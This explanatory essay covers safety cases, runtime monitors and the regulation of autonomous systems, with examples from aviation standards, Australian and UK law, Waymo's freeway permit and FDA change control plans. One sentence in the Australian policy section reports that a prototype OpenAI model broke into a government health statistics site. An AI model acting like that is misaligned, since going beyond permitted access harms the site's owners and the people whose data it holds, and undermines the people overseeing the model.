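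- **The mechanism:** a monitor, a switch and a recovery function keep the aircraft within the bounds.
- **The measurements:** an input manager checks data from unverified sources before the monitor uses them, for example by comparing independently measured variables with a known model of how they should behave together.

F3269-21 also requires designers to work out where this protection applies. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269*, a paper on the draft of this edition, that every operating point needs both a monitor that can detect trouble and a recovery function that works there. Suppose a drone's monitor works at any height up to 120 metres, but its parachute needs at least 30 metres to open. The drone has no protection below 30 metres, even though its monitor still works there. The designers would have to add another recovery method for low flight or forbid low flight,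 which is difficult because the drone has to land.

The protective parts must also meet the level of assurance that the function they protect would need without them. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) describe a typical aviation design in which the monitor is built to level A, the most demanding of five levels, and the complex function only to level C. They add that there is no broadly accepted way to determine failure rates for machine-learning components, so a design that relies on such a component alone is unlikely to be acceptable for anything but minor risks. They warn that simple range checks may not be enough to judge a neural network's output, but a more elaborate monitor is harder to verify.

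| | SACE 1.1 | UL 4600, third edition | ASTM F3269-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Autonomous systems in complex environments | Vehicles and products without human supervision | Aircraft functions that engineers cannot verify by the usual methods |
| What it leaves to others | The definition of "sufficiently safe", safety management in service, and groups of cooperating machines | Drivers' vigilance and most details of information security | Integration of hardware and software |

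None of the three was written for language-model agents, but their structure applies to them fairly well. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a whole-system approach for AI in general. Under this approach, the purchasing agent's safety case would cover the card, the supplier list and the manager's workload as well as the model. The F3269 test of coverage would also reveal any unchecked way to spend money, such as by e-mail.

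### Does a safety case only look for good news?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and may overlook or explain away contrary evidence. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe.

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 supports her argument. Fire broke out after the aircraft refuelled in flight, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found serious faults in the aircraft's safety case and a widespread assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades. The safety case should have exposed the danger, but producing it had become a paperwork exercise.

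Defenders can reply that a company without a safety case has the same bias but leaves less written evidence of it. A written argument gives a sceptical reviewer specific claims to attack. SACE helps by requiring a separate justification where confidence matters most, such as why anyone should believe the list of hazards is complete enough. The company can also write down in advance which findings would make it withdraw the claim, and pay people outside the project to look for them.

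This reply is persuasive only if reviewers are independent and can actually reject a case. McDermid and colleagues complain that other general frameworks for autonomous systems mostly lack objective criteria for compliance, though they are promoting a framework of their own. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) conceded in its guidance on the same subject that its objectives had a stronger basis in theory than in practice and were not yet "proven through use". Reviewers are in a stronger position when a claim includes a number. If a company claims one failure in a million hours based on 200,000 failure-free hours, its tests support a rate of only about one failure in 67,000 hours, and a reviewer can reject the claim however well the rest of the case is written.

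## Writing the zone into law and revising it

A reviewer who rejects a safety case can keep a system off the road only if the rejection has legal force. Laws use the idea of a guardrail in three ways. Some impose duties, called guardrails, on the organisation that builds or runs a system. Some limit where and in what conditions the system may operate. Others limit how far it may change before it needs a new approval. Under all three, the delivery robot's operator might have to name a person responsible for the robot, get a permit for particular pavements, and seek approval before installing retrained software.

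### Australia's ten guardrails

In September 2024 Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published two lists of ten guardrails. The *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) is for any organisation that uses AI, while *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) proposed mandatory guardrails for general-purpose models and for AI in high-risk settings. Both lists ask organisations to assign responsibility, manage risks, protect their data, test and monitor their systems, and keep people able to intervene. Organisations should also tell users when they are dealing with AI, let people challenge outcomes, share information along the supply chain, and keep records. The tenth guardrail in the voluntary list is to consult the people affected, whereas the mandatory list would require a formal assessment of compliance.

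The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails* sets out voluntary guardrails that don't themselves warn or block anything. An organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate, then writes measurable criteria for controlling each harm. The delivery robot's operator could therefore set the outer line at either 1.6 or 1.9 metres from the wall and comply, provided it justified the choice, tested the robot against it and kept monitoring. The guardrail on human control requires a competent person with the authority to intervene, but it doesn't require that the person can do so before the robot reaches the kerb.

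Leaving the numbers out makes sense because the same text has to cover recruitment software, chatbots and robots, and no single threshold would suit them all. Written criteria also give an auditor something definite to check. But the organisation that gains from a wide zone decides how wide it is, and the compulsory assessment would have certified only that the organisation had followed the process. The mandatory list might not have covered the delivery robot anyway, since the proposal names optimising parcel delivery among the low-risk uses that should proceed unimpeded.

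The mandatory list never became law. In December 2025 the government published a national AI plan that relied on existing laws instead. *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, a summary by the law firm MinterEllison, confirmed there would be no separate AI Act. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, left existing regulators in charge and added an AI Safety Institute to test models and advise those regulators. By then the department had issued a simpler successor to the voluntary list, with six practices instead of ten guardrails.

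Policy changed again in July 2026, when the prime minister announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* expected legislation early in 2027. Two months after the announcement, it emerged that a prototype OpenAI model had broken into a government health statistics site in June. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

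On 10 November the government said it would impose six duties on companies that develop the most advanced models, and create a regulator to enforce them. Companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The announcement did not define a serious risk or specify how quickly incidents must be reported. A parliamentary committee then made 46 recommendations, including that evaluators have "employee-like access" to the laboratories. These do not change the law either, as Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) noted in December.

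The November duties, like the ten guardrails, apply to the organisation. One accepted recommendation, for a new offence, comes closer to governing what a model does. The offence would apply to a company that creates a model and fails to take reasonable steps to stop it from doing harm (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). In Kaplow's terms this would be a standard, because a court would decide afterwards which steps had been reasonable.

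The United States has a similar voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it, and it cannot make a company stop using an unsafe model. An auditor may still find a weakness the company missed, and a company that ignored the finding would risk its reputation.

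### Permission tied to a place and a driver

Vehicle law sets out in much more detail what the machine may do. Under the UN regulation on automated driving systems, which the UN forum approved in June 2026, the manufacturer describes the car's operational design domain (the conditions it is designed for), presents a safety case and opens its safety management to audit. The approval authority checks the claims with track and road tests, and the manufacturer must report how the cars perform in service. The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

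The regulation falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. New regulations under the agreement take effect six months after the UN notifies the members, unless more than a fifth of them object, so this one could not apply before about the start of 2027. Countries outside the agreement, such as the United States and China, have a parallel text that they would have to write into their own law. In either case, the approval concerns the vehicle, and national traffic law still determines whether anyone may use it without a driver on a given road.

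Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The authorisation also specifies the locations and circumstances in which each self-driving feature may operate. A company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and the government can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives. That person becomes responsible again once the car has signalled for them to take over and the time allowed for doing so has run out.

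The Act requires ministers to write safety principles with two aims: authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads should be safer with them than without them. A fleet could meet the second aim but not the first. Suppose human drivers as a whole cause 10 injury crashes per 10 million miles, and careful and competent ones cause 6. A driverless fleet that causes 8 would make the roads safer if it replaced average drivers, but it would fail the first test. Keeping it off the road would mean 2 more injury crashes per 10 million miles, while allowing it would expose passengers to more risk than they would face with a careful and competent driver. Parliament required both, which is the more cautious option and probably the easier one to defend after a crash.

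The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. It brought forward a separate permit scheme, planned for spring 2026, so that companies could pilot driverless taxi and bus services. A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which can therefore veto the zone.

### Waymo's move onto the freeway

On 1 March 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, to carry paying passengers in parts of Los Angeles and on the San Francisco Peninsula, including on freeways at speeds up to 65 mph. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which decides where driverless cars may drive, had already accepted this expansion. Waymo gave the commission an updated passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as protecting and assisting riders. San Mateo County and other local authorities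 objected but could not veto the decision.

Waymo's main public evidence on crashes was a study by its own researchers, Kusano and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles*. Over those miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, the cars had roughly four-fifths fewer injury crashes per mile than the human benchmark, and the study explains how it adjusted the human figures. But the cars drove those miles on ordinary streets, so the study is much stronger evidence of safety in the old domain than in the new one. Raising the speed from 45 to 65 mph roughly doubles the braking distance, since (65 ÷ 45)² is about 2.1, and a car that has a problem on a freeway may have nowhere safe to stop.

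Waymo did not make full use of the permission straight away. It tested driverless freeway trips with employees, starting in Phoenix in January 2024, and opened freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area only in November 2025. For about 20 months, the legal zone was therefore wider than the one the company used. This caution is to Waymo's credit, but it was largely the company's own choice, and a less careful firm with the same permit could have moved faster.

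### Approving changes before they happen

A permit that assumes a fixed product becomes outdated when the product learns from data. In the United States, a medical device usually needs a new review if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. For software that improves with data, this means either frequent reviews or a product that stays worse than it could be. In December 2022, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan in effect sets a zone for future versions of the software, because the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission.

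The FDA's guidance, final since December 2024, divides a plan into three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, which must keep the device within its intended use.
- **Modification protocol:** how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update, including the criteria that an update must pass.
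- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and how the protocol controls those risks.

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that guides nurses and other users in taking ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and, in its January 2021 action plan, highlighted the manufacturer's use of a predetermined change control plan.

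The mechanism is easier to follow with invented numbers. Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays of adults, and the FDA has cleared it for two makes of scanner. The plan allows the company to retrain the software on new images and to add a third make. It does not cover children or other diseases. After retraining, the software must pass a test on images it has never seen. The test uses the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval, which for a detection rate *p* measured on *n* patients with the condition is approximately:

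p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Using the lower end prevents the company from passing with a lucky result on a few images. The plan requires at least 90 per cent overall and at least 85 per cent for the new scanner.

| Test | Collapsed lungs found | Detection rate | Lower end | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scanners | 378 of 400 | 94.5% | 92.3% | 90% | Pass |
| New scanner only | 72 of 80 | 90% | 83.4% | 85% | Fail |

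The company may not add the new scanner yet, although the overall result is good. To pass with the detection rate still at 90 per cent, it would need about 139 patients with collapsed lungs. The impact assessment should also have anticipated that learning from the third scanner's images might make the software worse on the first two. A full protocol would test each scanner separately and also limit false alarms.

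Uptake has been modest. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 entries in 2025, but counts based on its public summaries indicate that fewer than one in five of the devices it authorised in 2024 had plans for future updates. Most older devices predate the scheme. Manufacturers may also find it hard to describe next year's improvements precisely enough to have them approved now. The counts cover approved plans, not the updates made under them, so they do not measure whether patients have received better software sooner or whether any update did harm.

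Article 43(4) of the European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn in service, changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation do not count as substantial. The Act doesn't prescribe the FDA's three-part format. The FDA reviews every plan before authorising it, whereas many providers of high-risk systems under the AI Act assess their own compliance. A provider could therefore set generous limits on future changes and approve them itself, though market surveillance authorities can challenge this later.

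Providers do not yet have to comply with the Act's duties for high-risk systems. An EU amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives both dates.

### Who should draw the line

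The developer has the strongest claim to expertise because it knows what the system measures and how it fails. It can also change a threshold within hours, but it earns more when the zone is wider. Smith (2022), in *Inside the Pyramid*, a blog post for a York research programme on autonomous systems, contrasts propellers, whose hazards regulators can list, with automated lane keeping, for which no simple list exists. Where it is unclear what counts as safe enough, companies have more room to innovate, but also to lobby or even capture the regulatory framework.

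A standards body can pool the knowledge of many companies and revise a document faster than a parliament can revise a statute. *A Practical Multilevel Governance Framework for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Pöhler, Diepold and Wallach, 2024) presents standards and codes of conduct as part of the answer to the "pacing problem", the gap between slow rule-making and fast deployment. Nobody can enforce these directly, but insurers and research funders can make compliance a condition of coverage or funding. The paper also cites a warning that rules written by private bodies may lack legitimacy if the process is closed or its drafters represent few of the people affected. A standards body may also avoid the hardest choice, as happened with IEEE 2846, which names the assumptions designers must make but does not set their values.

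A regulator can demand evidence from a company and withdraw its permission. It answers to elected ministers, so its decisions have a better claim to legitimacy than a company's. But it often depends on the company for data, and may lack staff who can tell when the data are misleading. Smith argues that regulators need new skills in machine learning to know what questions to ask. A slow regulator can also do harm by keeping a safer version of a system out of use.

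The people near the machine bear much of the risk and may get little of the benefit. Smith cites a concern of the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, that automated vehicles may distribute risk unfairly and leave injured people with no human to blame. Residents also notice things that developers miss. In 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and asked the company to keep its cars off the roads while children travelled to and from school. Waymo declined, but recalled the software in December. However, residents cannot easily judge a braking model, and a neighbourhood may refuse a service that would mainly help disabled people living elsewhere.

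No single body is well placed to make the whole decision, so it makes sense to divide the work. Legislators should decide how much harm is acceptable, after public debate, because this is a question of values. Standards bodies can define how to measure that harm. The developer can then propose a boundary, and the regulator can accept or reject it based on independently checked evidence. People affected should be able to force a prompt review, though probably not to set the numbers.

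Anyone responsible for safety should be able to narrow the zone at once, subject to review, but widening it should require the regulator's consent. Under this arrangement, the Austin school district's request could have led to a temporary limit during school hours while the company repaired its software. The company would have lost a few hours of service a day.

### A procedure for moving the line

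Suppose the delivery robot's operator wants to move the outer line from 1.6 to 1.7 metres because its robots keep getting stuck behind rubbish bins. The change would cut the margin to the kerb from 0.4 metres to 0.3. The regulator allows at most one fall from the kerb in 10,000 hours. Before testing, the operator writes down the change, the reason for it, the evidence that would justify it and the events that would require reversing it. It then widens the zone in stages.

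| Stage | What happens | Evidence needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | All robots keep to 1.6 m, while the software records the moves it would have made with a line at 1.7 m | A person or separate program finds no dangerous move |
| Trial | 10 robots use 1.7 m on dry pavements, with staff close by | 3,000 hours without a fall |
| Provisional | 100 robots use 1.7 m in all permitted weather | 30,000 hours without a fall |
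| Renewable permission | The whole fleet uses 1.7 m for two years | The fleet still meets the original limit |

If each robot works 2,000 hours a year, the trial and provisional stages take about eight weeks each. The trial alone supports a claim of only one fall in 1,000 hours, ten times the tolerated rate, so staff have to stay close to the robots. The provisional stage, which resembles what Smith calls "probation in the field", supports the claim of one fall in 10,000 hours if it includes enough rain and crowded pavements. Otherwise the operator should extend the stage until it does.

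A test that allows no falls will reject some good robots. Robots that fall once in 100,000 hours have a tenth of the permitted fall rate, but a fleet of them still has about a 26 per cent chance of at least one fall in 30,000 combined hours. The plan could allow one harmless fall if the fleet then completes 47,000 hours in total without another. This raises the probability of accepting robots exactly at the limit from 5 per cent to about 8. The operator has to choose this rule in advance, because if it extends the test only after seeing a bad result, it can keep testing until the results improve.

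The line should return to 1.6 metres immediately, without waiting for the statistics, if a fall injures someone, if two sensors disagree about the distance to the kerb, or if monitoring data stop arriving. If the robot gets new wheels or retrained software, the change should go back to an earlier stage, because the existing evidence predates that modification.

Near misses can give an earlier warning than falls. Suppose that, at the tolerated rate of falls, a robot's wheels come within 10 centimetres of the kerb 50 times as often as it falls. A fleet of 100 would then have about 19 near misses a week. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce 38 in a week, whereas a doubling in the rate of falls could take months to detect. Before relying on near misses, the operator should check that they have the same causes as falls.

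Reporting rules affect how much of this evidence reaches the regulator. A company that expects a fine for every incident it reports has a reason to define incidents narrowly. The Australian committee recommended that regulators not use information from certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, although they could still investigate independently and penalise what they found. That seems a reasonable compromise, as long as failing to report carries its own penalty.

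Narrowing the zone needs a plan too. When the line returns to 1.6 metres, a robot at 1.65 metres is outside the zone, so the software needs a safe way to bring it back. Engineers should also check that the narrower zone still leaves the robot a permitted move from every position.

Gradual drift is harder to prevent because every step can look reasonable. If each request raises the estimated risk by up to 10 per cent over the previous version, seven approved requests could raise it by 95 per cent (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95). The regulator should therefore compare every proposal with the version it originally approved and with the fixed limit on harm. American medical device law has a similar safeguard. When a manufacturer seeks clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an older one that has a change control plan, it must compare the new device with the older one as it was before any changes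 under the plan.

The pressures that Rasmussen described also affect the people who handle the requests. A regulator can check for this by reviewing all the requests together. If nine out of ten ask for a wider zone, and none followed a discovery that the old line was too strict, commercial pressure is the most likely explanation. Pöhler and colleagues list sunset clauses, which make a rule expire after a set period, as one way to keep regulation up to date. When a rule widening the zone expires, the line should return to 1.6 metres, so that the operator has to produce current evidence to keep the extra 10 centimetres.
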